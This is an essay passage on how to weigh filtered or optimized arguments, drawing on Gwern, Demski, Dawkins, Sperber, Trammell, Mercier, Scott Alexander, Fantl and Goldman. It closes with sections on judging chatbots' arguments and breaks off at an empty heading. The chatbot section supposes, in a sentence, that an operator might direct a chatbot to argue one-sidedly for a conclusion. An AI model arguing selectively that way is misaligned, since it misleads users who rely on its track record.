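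Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume, with some justification, that listeners do not make this correction. Even researchers find it hard to adjust for the fact that someone chose a hypothesis after looking at the data, and experimental economists only recently began registering their hypotheses publicly in advance.

Their example of two stock analysts shows how persuading by interpretation differs from selective reporting. The analyst who cherry-picks points out that 1999 was a great year for corporate earnings. The one who persuades by interpretation urges clients to look at every year and notice how different 1995 to 1999 look from all the years before. More data can help the second analyst, because a longer record has more points at which the analyst can say that things changed.

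Persuaders of this kind face a limit, because an account can change listeners' minds a great deal only if it treats the facts as remarkable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam observe that nobody can use a single free throw to show that a player is the next LeBron James, because plenty of people make free throws. Persuasion by interpretation works best where outcomes are close to random, as in financial markets, because the true account then fits the past badly.

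A judge might respond by requiring accounts from anyone with a stake in the answer to fit the data better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam tried this in their model and found that misleading accounts could still succeed. The stricter standard also tended to make listeners respond less to all data, including data they should respond to. An investor who discounts an entrepreneur's account because of its source may therefore ignore a real change in the entrepreneur's prospects.

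### When a weak argument counts against its claim

People who trust arguments on their merits have a good reply to much of this. In the sealed-box story, Yudkowsky treats the arguer's conclusion as evidence only of which owner paid more. But the arguer still has to find arguments for that conclusion, which should be harder when the box is empty. A convincing case shows that an arguer of that skill could find one, and that is more likely if the claim is true. Even the best of ten drafts multiplied the odds by 1.5. If false claims were as easy to defend as true ones, the judge's standards for what is convincing would be at fault.

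The reply holds when a judge knows only that an argument passed. But judges usually also notice whether it passed easily or barely. A mediocre argument from an advocate who should have had better ones can make a claim less likely.

Gwern's *Biased information as anti-information* (2012) sets out this idea and includes a chat log in which a participant called nshepperd works through an example. In the example, arguments for a true claim have an average quality of 1.05 and arguments for a false claim have an average of 0.95, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

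All four arguments are better than the average argument for a true claim, and alone they would multiply the odds by about 2.3. But the listener also knows that the other six scored below 1.07, or the advocate would have used them. An argument has a 54% chance of scoring below 1.07 if the claim is true and a 73% chance if it is false, so each unseen argument multiplies the odds by about 0.74. Including all six lowers the combined factor to 0.40, and a claim that started at 50% falls to 29%. If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, only two would be unseen, the combined factor would be 1.29, and the same four arguments would support the claim.

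Gwern rates his confidence in the idea as "unlikely". He offered it as a possible explanation of the backfire effect, a reported tendency of corrections to strengthen the false beliefs they target, and he notes that a later replication of one of the main experiments did not find the effect. The calculation holds whether or not people reason this way. It shows that knowing how hard an advocate searched can weaken an argument or even turn it into evidence against its conclusion.

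Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he jokes that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. But weak arguments for a claim are evidence against it only if the advocate knows the good arguments and wants to use them. A creationist met by chance may argue badly, so five minutes with him reveal little about the best case for creationism. A persuader could also pay someone to defend a claim badly in order to discredit it.

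The inference can also fail when the persuader has optimized for a different audience. A campaign that tests ten arguments on the general public will run the one that moves the public most. A toxicologist who finds that argument feeble has learned more about the test audience than about the chemical. She should not conclude that the campaign had nothing better, because it may have set aside an argument that only toxicologists would have appreciated.

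### How hard it is to allow for a filter

All these corrections require the judge to guess how the persuader chose what to present. This is manageable when there are only a few candidate rules. Suppose the listener in the coin example thinks it equally likely that the speaker picked three flips at random in advance, named three heads at random, or named every head. The first rule gives 89%, the second 59% and the third 6%. Their average, weighted by how often each rule would produce this exact report, is 57%.

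Real persuaders could be following any of countless rules. *Filtered Evidence*, a guide on the rationality forum LessWrong, says that such evidence can be very misleading but remains useful "if considered with care". It lists the post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), in which the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that perfect care is impossible even when the speaker never lies.

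Demski sketches a proof that no listener who hears a series of statements can satisfy four conditions at once. First, the listener trusts that whatever the speaker asserts is true. Second, it never gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Third, it leaves open the possibility that the speaker is working through any list of statements that a computer program could generate. Fourth, a program could compute the listener's beliefs.

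The conflict arises roughly as follows. Suppose the speaker has been reciting theorems of arithmetic, and the listener has become more than half sure that the speaker will eventually recite them all. Since the speaker is honest, the listener must already be more than half sure of each theorem still to come. It must also be less than half sure of every statement that arithmetic refutes, because the negation of each such statement is a theorem. The listener's beliefs would then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do. This problem arises even if the listener can predict the speaker's next sentence, because its beliefs must agree with everything the speaker will eventually say.

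This is a worst case, and people weighing a glyphosate review do not need beliefs that are consistent across all of arithmetic. The theorem does not apply to a listener who tolerates some inconsistency or considers only a few rules, and such a listener can still handle the coin correctly. But Demski's argument counts against the hope that a judge could work out exactly how much evidence any honest persuader's statements provide by reasoning correctly about how the persuader selected them.

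Judges can learn more by asking how a persuader selected its argument than by trying to deduce it. A persuader can record how many drafts it wrote, which audience it tested them on and what it left out, and each answer would replace a guess in the calculations above. Sutherland asked OpenAI for this kind of information when he called for a list of the problems its model had failed to solve.

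## Arguments that spread because they persuade

Sutherland could ask OpenAI for its failures because OpenAI had done the selecting, but when an argument has spread by word of mouth, there is nobody to ask. Suppose two versions of an argument, one with an awkward qualification and one without, start with equally many tellers, and each teller tells ten people. If 10% of listeners repeat the qualified version and 12% repeat the unqualified one, the first keeps the same number of tellers while the second gains 20% each round. After ten rounds the unqualified version has six times as many tellers as the other, and after twenty it has 38 times as many. A newcomer will then almost certainly hear the unqualified version, even though nobody compared the two. The effect is much like that of a persuader presenting the best of ten drafts.

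Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, coined the word "meme" for anything that spreads from brain to brain by imitation, such as a tune, a fashion or an idea. His later notes to the chapter point out that Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the hissing "s" and hard "k" of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so children who don't know the words pick up the wrong ones. He offers this explanation as a guess and says an experiment should test it, but it shows how a version can take over without anyone preferring it, for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

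### Appeal and truth

Dawkins holds that many ideas survive because of their psychological appeal. He thinks the threat of hell fire, which is very effective at enforcing religious observance, lasted because it made such a deep impression on people, and he doubts that priests were clever enough to have designed it. He adds that a belief in blind faith survives by discouraging people from looking for evidence. In a later essay, *Viruses of the Mind* (1991), he remarks that computer viruses may perform about equally well whether natural selection or human designers shape them. If the same is true of arguments, a judge can't assume that an argument is less slanted than a campaign's just because no campaign produced it.

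In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins says that a scientific idea spreads according to how acceptable scientists find it. He also thinks modern science is better than ancient science, so he does not claim that appeal always beats truth. *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?* (1994) objects that he downplays the role of truth and logic in deciding which theories survive. That criticism fits his writing on religion better than his remarks on science.

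The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues in *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005) that people reconstruct what they hear, rather than copy it, using the speaker's words, the situation and what they already know. Someone who watches a cook make a soufflé, for example, wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce every gesture. Retellings therefore change all the time, but they tend to drift toward certain versions, which he calls attractors. According to his *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (1996), changes near an attractor are small and cancel out, so the result looks like faithful copying.

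Sperber says that most blatantly false ideas never catch on. Those about supernatural beings catch on partly because they contradict common sense in striking ways, as when a dragon belongs to several species at once. But his account gives a judge a reason for caution that Dawkins's does not. If a qualification is hard to remember, it can disappear as honest people retell an argument, without any of them deciding to leave it out. And when many people give the same version of an argument, they may do so because that version is easy for human minds to reconstruct.

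### Why those who know the arguments best tend to believe them

Listeners also select themselves, as the economist Philip Trammell describes in a blog post, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* In his model, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Each listener judges the strength of each round with a random error that averages zero. Unimpressed listeners drop out. The rest explain what still bothers them, hear a second round in reply, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

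Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a series of arguments for a false claim, and each person leaves after the first argument they find unconvincing. Of these people, 200 are lenient and have a 90% chance of finding any given argument convincing. The other 800 are strict and have a 10% chance. Each person's chance stays the same from one argument to the next.

| Round | People who hear the argument | People who find it convincing | Share |
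|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| 2 | 260 | 170 | 65% |
| 3 | 170 | 147 | 86% |

A believer could truthfully say that 86% of the people who have heard the third argument accept it. The rate is that high because 162 of the 170 people who have heard it are lenient, not because the argument is any better than the first. If all 1,000 people had heard it, only 26% would have accepted it.

This result depends on the fixed leanings. If everyone had the same 26% chance of accepting each argument, agreement would stay at 26% in every round. So the random errors in Trammell's model raise agreement only if something carries over from one round to the next, such as a listener's temperament or the confidence gained from accepting earlier arguments. Both kinds of carryover are fairly common.

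A true claim with better arguments can end up with less agreement than a false one among the people still listening. Suppose lenient listeners accept each of the true claim's arguments 95% of the time and strict listeners 40%. Agreement with the true claim then rises from 51% to 60% to 72% over three arguments, starting higher than agreement with the false claim but finishing lower. The false claim's weak early arguments drive away nearly all the strict listeners, so only eight hear its third argument, compared with 128 for the true claim. Fraudsters who send implausible emails about foreign fortunes may benefit in the same way, since people who would later have caused trouble never reply.

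Good arguments would also produce high agreement among people who know a subject deeply, so Trammell's model is no reason to think that specialists are usually wrong. But it implies that their agreement is weaker evidence when they chose to keep listening because they were already persuaded. A judge would learn more from people who had to hear the whole case, even if its beginning didn't persuade them.

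Trammell describes a further problem with long arguments whose steps each seem plausible. Suppose an argument has ten steps and 90% of listeners accept each one, independently of the others. Only 35% accept all ten. The other 65% reject different steps, each of which most listeners accept, so believers can dismiss every skeptic's objection as one that hardly anybody shares. But if each step has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. Most skeptics are therefore right to doubt the argument, even though each is probably wrong about the step she rejected.

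### Critics select too

The spread of an argument depends on the people who attack it as well as those who like it. Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014), in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, point out that the theory of selection doesn't specify what does the selecting. They argue that scientific institutions give evidence and criticism more influence and everything else less. Scientists seldom refute their own favorite hypotheses, but their colleagues readily try. Early geneticists disliked the idea that genes were material things, but their own findings eventually pushed them toward it. Major European universities once taught phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, but it collapsed as the evidence against it grew.

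Boudry and colleagues also note that many scientific theories fit human intuition badly. People naturally think of a species as having a fixed essence, and they misremember the theory of natural selection in ways that bring it closer to that intuition. Biologists would have been unlikely to adopt natural selection for its appeal, so the evidence that Darwin and his supporters collected better explains its success.

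Surviving criticism can be strong evidence that an argument's claim is true. Suppose ten informed critics examine an argument. Each has a 30% chance of exposing it if its claim is false and a 5% chance of wrongly discrediting it if its claim is true. An argument for a false claim survives all ten 2.8% of the time, and one for a true claim survives 60% of the time. Survival therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 21. The judge benefits from repeated attempts here, as did the persuader who could draft ten arguments. As with drafts, though, ten critics who miss the same flaws provide little more evidence than one.

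Ordinary listeners may be harder to persuade than comparisons between arguments and viruses imply. In *Not Born Yesterday*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that people have "open vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms that guard against harmful beliefs while letting good evidence through. Mercier (2021) writes in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. He concludes that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns nearly always fail. His cases range from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to a UNE notice for one of his lectures, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*.

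Mercier's "nearly always" is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which chatbots shifted people's opinions. But chatbots, unlike campaign posters, can answer an individual's questions, and the most effective ones supplied facts and evidence, which is roughly what Mercier says people respond to. So his view is more plausible for slogans than for arguments.

Even if Mercier is right that people reject most of what they hear, the arguments they accept may still be false, because the vigilance he describes consists partly of comparing a message with existing beliefs. This works well when those beliefs are accurate, but it lets through errors that agree with errors people already hold. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* makes a similar objection, that people are credulous toward views that fit their own and that deceivers can exploit this. The review also retells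 Mercier's story of giving twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet. Mercier had not checked that the man was a doctor, but he explains that once he accepted it, trusting him with the money followed logically.

### When criticism wins

Whether appeal or criticism has more influence on an argument's spread depends partly on who repeats it. In the 1950s Immanuel Velikovsky explained stories in the Bible by catastrophes in the solar system. As Boudry and colleagues recount, his theories drew tremendous public support, though experts rejected them. Phrenology likewise lasted a long time on the fringes of science after it had failed in the mainstream. An argument's survival is stronger evidence for it when it comes from a specialist who had to defend it to other specialists than when it comes from an enthusiast, even if the wording is the same.

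It also matters whether people are harmed by the mistakes they repeat. Mercier says that people hold most popular false beliefs "reflectively", so the beliefs have little effect on what they do. The term comes from Sperber, whose *Intuitive and reflective beliefs* (1997) uses it for beliefs that people accept because they trust a source or find an explicit argument for them convincing. Mercier takes the small effect on behavior as a sign that people are not very gullible, but it also means that experience rarely corrects such beliefs. Most people who have an opinion about glyphosate, for example, will never learn from experience whether it was right.

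Even a harmful mistake can last if the harm appears late. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day removing cyanide from bitter manioc, a root their families eat. Boiling the root removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate symptoms, so a sensible person could argue that the other steps, which take days, are wasted effort. The argument would be convincing but wrong, because skipping those steps causes chronic poisoning. The poisoning would appear only years later, when few people would connect it with the change in cooking. Families who keep to the custom without being able to justify it stay healthier than those who follow the argument.

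An argument's survival is also strong evidence only if refutations reach the people who heard the argument. With the ten critics above, survival multiplied the odds by 21, but only for a reader who would have heard about any successful attack. If a refutation reaches the reader 90% of the time, having heard none multiplies the odds by about 5. If it reaches the reader half the time, the factor is 1.6, even though the critics are just as good at finding flaws. How far refutations travel surely varies a great deal between a specialist journal and a group of friends.

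Trammell's dropouts make this worse, because people who find the first argument unconvincing have little reason to study the third, let alone publish a reply. In the invented example, only eight strict listeners hear the third argument for the false claim. Believers may sincerely report that nobody has refuted that argument, but hardly anyone inclined to refute it has examined it.

### Why sincerity is no protection

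People are often less wary of an argument when they learn that the speaker believes it and has nothing to gain. The speaker's sincerity and lack of a stake are reasonable protection against lies and paid advocacy, but the argument may have gone through many rounds of selection for persuasiveness before the speaker heard it. A toxicologist who cited the glyphosate review in good faith in 2010 would have passed on whatever choices Monsanto's staff had made in it. If an argument spread by repetition, everyone who made or repeated it may have been honest.

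A sincere recommendation shows that one more person found the argument convincing. But people who found it unconvincing rarely repeat it, so a listener who hears it from five friends doesn't know how many other people it failed to persuade. The five friends may not have judged it independently either. Sperber writes in Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* that when people only half understand a belief, they hold it mainly on the authority of its source. Each person in a chain of honest speakers can rely on the one before, and there may be no one in the chain who has checked the argument.

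Traditions of Conflict quotes a passage from Mercier's book about a used-car salesman who may sincerely believe that a car would suit the customer. Asked whether the car has ever been in an accident, he says no without having tried to find out, even though the dealership bought it suspiciously cheaply. The buyer ends up with the same bad car as if the salesman had lied. The buyer would do better to ask what the salesman did to find out. Similarly, someone who hears an argument from a sincere friend can ask where the friend first heard it and what the best-informed person who rejects it would say.

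## Refusing to be moved by arguments one cannot judge

Asking what a well-informed critic would say helps only if the listener can tell whether the critic is right. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found that he could not do this in ancient history. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* when he was young and finding it so obviously correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he read the rebuttals, he could not believe he had been so dumb. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He kept changing his mind this way for several more rounds.

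Reading other crackpots changed Alexander's mind. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization or a meteor's tsunamis. Alexander concluded that he was simply gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone has a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked completely differently, he would rather not hear it. If they insist, he will say that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

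### Equal pass rates

Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian action. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, he learns nothing from how convincing an argument is, and he should keep the probability he started with. In the pass-rate model, a judge who accepts 90% of the arguments for true claims and 90% of those for false ones should likewise leave a claim's odds unchanged when its argument passes.

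Judges can also use the contradictory crackpots to measure how often they accept false arguments. Normally that requires knowing which claims are false. But at least three of the four accounts of the Flood must be false, whichever they are, so a reader convinced by all four has accepted at least three false arguments. A judge who accepts half of all false arguments would do that one time in eight, and a judge who accepts 10% of them would do it one time in a thousand. People can test themselves in any field by reading the best cases for several incompatible positions. They will do worse on this test than they do with ordinary false arguments, because books by successful crackpots have already convinced many readers, but those are also the arguments a gullible reader most needs to worry about.

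A judge is unlikely to accept arguments for true and false claims at exactly the same rate. Suppose he accepts 95% of arguments for true claims and 85% of those for false ones. Accepting an argument then raises a claim's probability from 10% to only 11%, but rejecting one cuts the claim's odds to a third of what they were. A listener who finds nearly everything convincing should therefore treat an unconvincing argument for his own view as evidence against that view.

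In *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter called satt explains why false arguments might do well. Most people who believe in plate tectonics have never looked up the evidence, while someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking probably has, if only to attack it. The believer may well lose the debate even though plate tectonics is true. Another commenter points out that people known to be persuadable attract unsavory characters. A reputation for refusing to be moved might therefore improve the arguments a person hears.

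A third commenter proposes the less drastic rule of accepting arguments one understands and rejecting those one merely can't counter. That would help a listener who can tell the difference, but doing so can be hard. Velikovsky's book had seemed perfect to Alexander, and the participants whom Gehlbach and colleagues gave half the relevant information also thought they knew enough.

### From no evidence to no doubt

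Alexander goes further than his premise allows when he says he will not admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. If he gave the new theory of the Bronze Age a 2% chance before the conversation, an argument that multiplies its odds by 1 leaves that chance at 2%.

The difference between 2% and zero matters if the professors later change their minds. Suppose archaeologists eventually accept 40% of true theories of this kind and 0.2% of false ones. Their acceptance would multiply the theory's odds by 200, raising its probability from 2% to about 80%. No evidence could raise a probability of zero. Since Alexander's policy is to believe the professors, he needs to give the theory some probability now so that he can follow them if they come to accept it.

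He may only mean that he will not admit the possibility aloud. That would be sensible with a skilled arguer, who could claim that the stakes are high enough to act on even a 2% chance. Pascal's Mugging, which Alexander mentions, works this way. A stranger promises an immense reward for the listener's wallet and argues that even a tiny chance of the reward is worth more than the wallet. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning or met anyone who lives by its implications.

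### The limits and costs that Alexander accepts

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except when he meets infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He recommends that other people refuse much more often, and says that acting on ideas because the arguments for them seem good is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. He thinks politicians, dishonest businessmen and romantic partners could talk the average uneducated person into anything if that person followed this strategy. Such people protect themselves by rejecting any belief that sounds weird.

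Alexander admits that what sounds weird depends on upbringing, and that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. A policy of rejecting weird beliefs therefore protects whatever beliefs a person acquired first, including any that came from an earlier persuader. Alexander also says that people who never learn to resist arguments they cannot judge are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and publicize it until others consider it. So the policy works best when most people follow it but a few do not.

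Alexander's account of doctors suggests a better way to resist arguments one cannot judge. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and then that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. Because so many studies are wrong, doctors wait for repeated studies, and for institutions to sift them, before changing their practice. They still respond to evidence, which Alexander no longer does in ancient history, but they leave the checking to people who can do it.

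Someone who wants to follow Alexander also has to know in which fields to refuse to be moved by arguments. He learned that he was gullible about ancient history because he happened to read rebuttals and rival theories. If he had stopped after *Ages in Chaos*, he would have thought he could trust his own judgment on the subject.

### Knowing that an argument misleads

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a similar refusal in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, but bases it on what the listener knows rather than what the listener can't judge. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies* (2024) summarizes his argument in three steps. First, people can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even when they have spent time on an argument against it, find every step compelling and can't locate a flaw. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are an uncontroversial case.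 Second, people should act on what they know. For example, someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion. So people who know that an argument is misleading should disregard it.

Fantl also holds that lacking expertise can help someone know that an argument misleads. His reason fits the pass-rate model. Suppose an amateur would find no flaw in 95% of sound arguments and 90% of misleading ones. An expert would also find no flaw in 95% of sound arguments, but in only 10% of misleading ones. Both start out 99% sure of a claim and then meet an argument against it that looks flawless to them. The expert should drop to about 91%, but the amateur should drop only to 98.9%, because misleading arguments look flawless to the amateur almost as often as sound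 ones do.

A reviewer of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that an amateur who can't find the flaws in bad arguments against climate science would also have missed flaws in the arguments for it, which leaves open what justified the belief to begin with. The reviewer answers by appealing to the agreement of experts. He can dismiss a clever attack on the law of non-contradiction (the principle that no statement is both true and false) because he has reason to believe that most logicians find fault with the attack.

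Fantl replies that amateurs can have extremely strong support for beliefs outside their expertise, such as that the Earth goes around the sun or that chlorophyll makes plants green. But most people learned these from teachers and books, which suggests that the reviewer is right about where the support comes from. Fantl also thinks people can know some things because they are obvious, such as that certain acts are horribly wrong, but this is more plausible for claims about cruelty than for claims about toxicology.

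The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who know the same thing and then meet a counterargument that neither can find a flaw in. Fantl's view seems to imply that the expert could lose her knowledge while the novice, watching her lose it, kept his. Fantl's later reply largely removes this problem. He says that a novice who learns that an expert found no flaw has more evidence than the argument alone provides, and may then lose the knowledge too.

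Fantl admits that his principle does not tell people when they know something. He compares it to the principle that it is safe to fire an empty gun, which is true even though someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may kill with it. The comparison is fair, but people who are wrong about a controversial question usually think they know the answer. Someone whom a campaign has misled could sincerely follow Fantl's principle and use it to reject the correction.

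Fantl's argument does refute the common demand that anyone who can't answer an argument must become less confident. He replies that the arguer has to show that the listener didn't know the claim in the first place, which the listener's failure to find a flaw doesn't show on its own.

Fantl would probably object to Alexander's nodding. He thinks it is misleading to act open-minded toward people after deciding to reject their arguments, since they might not have bothered to argue had they known. But admitting to a closed mind usually alienates them, so he often recommends not engaging at all. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that engaging can do good even when one's own mind is closed. Fantl concedes that some people manage to do this honestly, particularly with close friends.

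### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl knowingly accepts a conclusion that many philosophers have tried to avoid. In a 1972 lecture, the logician Saul Kripke pointed out that if someone knows a claim is true, any evidence against it must be misleading. People who want above all to keep their true beliefs should therefore resolve, once they know something, never to let future evidence change their minds about it. This is the dogmatism paradox, in which plausible premises seem to recommend a closed mind about everything one knows.

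The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates this refusal with a parked car. The owner knows the car is in the lot. Doug, a reliable colleague, then reports that he saw a tow truck take a car just like it. If the car is in the lot, Doug's report is misleading, so the owner dismisses it. By the same reasoning, he dismisses a call from the towing company, and then the sight of the empty space.

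The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who introduced the paradox in print, gave the standard reply in 1973. Because of Doug's report, the owner may no longer know that the car is in the lot. In that case, the owner also no longer knows that the report is misleading, and so has no right to ignore it.

Kripke, however, was talking about a resolution made in advance. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, points out that the owner still knows where the car is before Doug speaks, so Harman's reply does not explain why the owner shouldn't avoid Doug, or take a pill to keep from changing his mind.

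One answer is that people can know something and still have a small chance of being wrong about it. Suppose the owner is 95% sure that the car is in the lot, and Doug's reports about cars are right 99% of the time. The owner will be right 95% of the time if he ignores Doug, and 99% of the time if he changes his mind whenever Doug says the car is gone. Salow cites a 1967 result by I. J. Good, who argued that free evidence, properly used, never leaves a person worse off on average.

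Salow thinks the puzzle can be solved without these probabilities. Someone who believes a claim may worry that reading a book against it can only do harm, because it will either change nothing or make her lose a true belief. Salow's solution is for her to suppose that reading the book would make a difference, and ask whether she would then be better off not reading it. Reading it would make a difference only if it contained strong evidence against her belief. If she supposes that it does, she may no longer be entitled to assume that the belief is true, or that losing it would leave her worse off.

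*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) instead accepts the paradox's conclusion, arguing that people who want above all to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones may reasonably ignore evidence against what they know. It also quotes Kripke's later remark that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational.

Two of Salow's qualifications matter more for optimized persuaders than the paradox itself does. He assumes that people expect to respond to evidence rationally, and says that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic when they don't expect to. Alexander avoids arguments about the Bronze Age for this reason. The car's owner would be right only 5% of the time if he trusted everyone as much as he trusts Doug and a prankster always told him that the car was gone.

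In Salow's other qualification, someone picks a newspaper for the reader because it contradicts what the reader believes. The reader can reasonably keep the belief, since reports picked this way are mostly false. An argument that a campaign selected for its conclusion deserves similar treatment, although the campaign may have chosen the conclusion because it was true.

A reader who gives an argument no weight as evidence for its conclusion can still learn other things from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intelligence analysts in the Second World War searched German propaganda for clues about shortages, bombing accuracy and rivalries within the military. Similarly, a reader who doesn't trust a company's claims about its product can learn from them which criticisms worry the company.

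### How a novice can choose between experts

Alexander's policy requires him to know whom to believe instead. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments, their credentials and what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, their track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

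The arguments are of limited help to a novice, because they rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't check. But a novice can sometimes learn indirectly from a debate. If one expert answers all of her opponent's points and he leaves several of hers unanswered, that suggests she knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether her answers are correct. Goldman warns that smooth and quick replies are much weaker signs, since coaching can produce them. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who says that demeanor is especially untrustworthy where people can make good money from it, as they could in the days of the sophists and still can in court.

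The number of experts on each side can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose three experts each accept 60% of arguments for true claims and 10% of arguments for false ones. If all three independently accept an argument, the odds that its claim is true rise by a factor of 216. If two of them only repeat the first, the odds rise by a factor of 6. A novice should therefore ask whether the other experts would have objected if the first had been wrong.

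Track records are harder to fake when they consist of predictions, because even if only experts can judge a prediction when it is made, anyone may be able to check it later. For example, a novice needs no archaeology to see whether a dig found what an archaeologist predicted. But predictions about many questions on which people want advice, such as whether a chemical causes cancer decades later, can't be checked in time.

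### When experts are targets of persuasion

Deference leaves the checking to people who are more likely to get it right, but it also gives persuaders a reason to try to influence those people. If Monsanto employees did write much of the glyphosate review, as the emails suggest, they also got the names of a pathologist and two toxicologists on it, which a novice following Goldman's list in 2010 would have counted in the review's favor.

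Persuaders can also target experts. If a company shows a toxicologist only the draft most likely to convince her, her acceptance is weaker evidence that the draft is right. Deferring to her is still better than trusting a novice who accepts everything, but by a much smaller margin. Experts are harder to mislead when they judge separately and some of them gain by finding faults. A novice should also give extra weight to opinions that experts formed before anyone had a reason to influence them.

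In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve deference at all. He argues that experts are influenced by the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices or even chance. Because this claim is limited to judgments under uncertainty, it applies better to a forecast of next year's economy than to the claim that plants contain chlorophyll. And even if Alexander and an archaeologist shared the same biases, the archaeologist would be a better judge of Bronze Age pottery after handling thousands of pieces.

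Mizrahi's doubts are more troubling in fields without a settled view. If specialists divide evenly between two incompatible answers, at least half of them are wrong, and a novice who chooses which side to trust is only choosing a conclusion. Alexander's advice to stick with one's prior helps little here, because the prior may come from whichever side the novice heard first. Suspending judgment is usually better, but a patient whose doctors disagree about an operation must still decide whether to have it, and refusing to be moved by either side amounts to deciding against it.

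### When the arguer is a chatbot

People who talk to chatbots often face arguments they can't judge. Chatbots like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments can make more factual claims in one conversation than most users would look up. Alexander's reasoning applies here with little change, so if a chatbot can defend a false answer as convincingly as a true one, the user should give its arguments no weight.

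The user can still give weight to the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot correctly answered 90% of past questions of the same kind, its answer is evidence even if its explanation adds nothing. The user then defers to a track record, as with one of Goldman's experts. Relying on the track record fails if an operator has instructed the chatbot to argue for one conclusion, because the chatbot is then in the position of Yudkowsky's clever arguer.

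The harm from refusing to be moved by a chatbot's arguments depends on how often the chatbot is right when it contradicts the user's other sources. Suppose specialists are right on 95% of a set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a chatbot is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 140 questions, with the specialists right on 95 and the chatbot right on 45. A user who always sides with the specialists does better than one who follows the chatbot, but still gets wrong the 45 questions that only the chatbot answered correctly.

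If the chatbot improves until it is right 99% of the time, they disagree on about 59 questions and the chatbot is right on about 50 of them. The same refusal now blocks five corrections for every error it prevents. The chatbot's arguments would sound convincing in both cases, so the user would have to check its record to learn that it had improved. These figures somewhat favor the chatbot, because it learned from much of what specialists have written and probably shares some of their mistakes.

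Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Even a user who expects the chatbot to be right five times in six should refuse if acting on a false answer would do more than five times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good. This supports refusing when a chatbot argues for giving away one's savings or stopping a medicine, but it gives little reason to reject a correction to the date of a battle.

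Often the user can have someone else check the argument. If a chatbot warns that two of a user's medicines are dangerous together, a pharmacist can check the warning the same day, even if the user doesn't understand the pharmacology. Someone who nodded and forgot about the warning, as Alexander does with theories of the Bronze Age, might go on taking both medicines. Waiting is riskier when no specialist has looked at the question yet. A layperson loses almost nothing by waiting for mathematicians to confirm a theorem about polynomial equations, but a patient with a fast-growing tumor could lose a great deal by waiting for doctors to confirm a treatment that an AI system had correctly recommended.

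## Setting persuaders against each other

A judge who cannot check an argument and has no neutral specialist to ask can still listen to someone who wants the argument to fail. Courts depend on this. Each side pays lawyers to win, and a jury that knows less about the subject than the witnesses do hears both sides before deciding. An opponent can also obtain evidence that ordinary readers can't, as happened with the glyphosate review. The people who sued Monsanto had a reason to look for its internal emails and the legal power to demand them, while a subscriber to the journal could only read the review.

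### When opposed interests are enough

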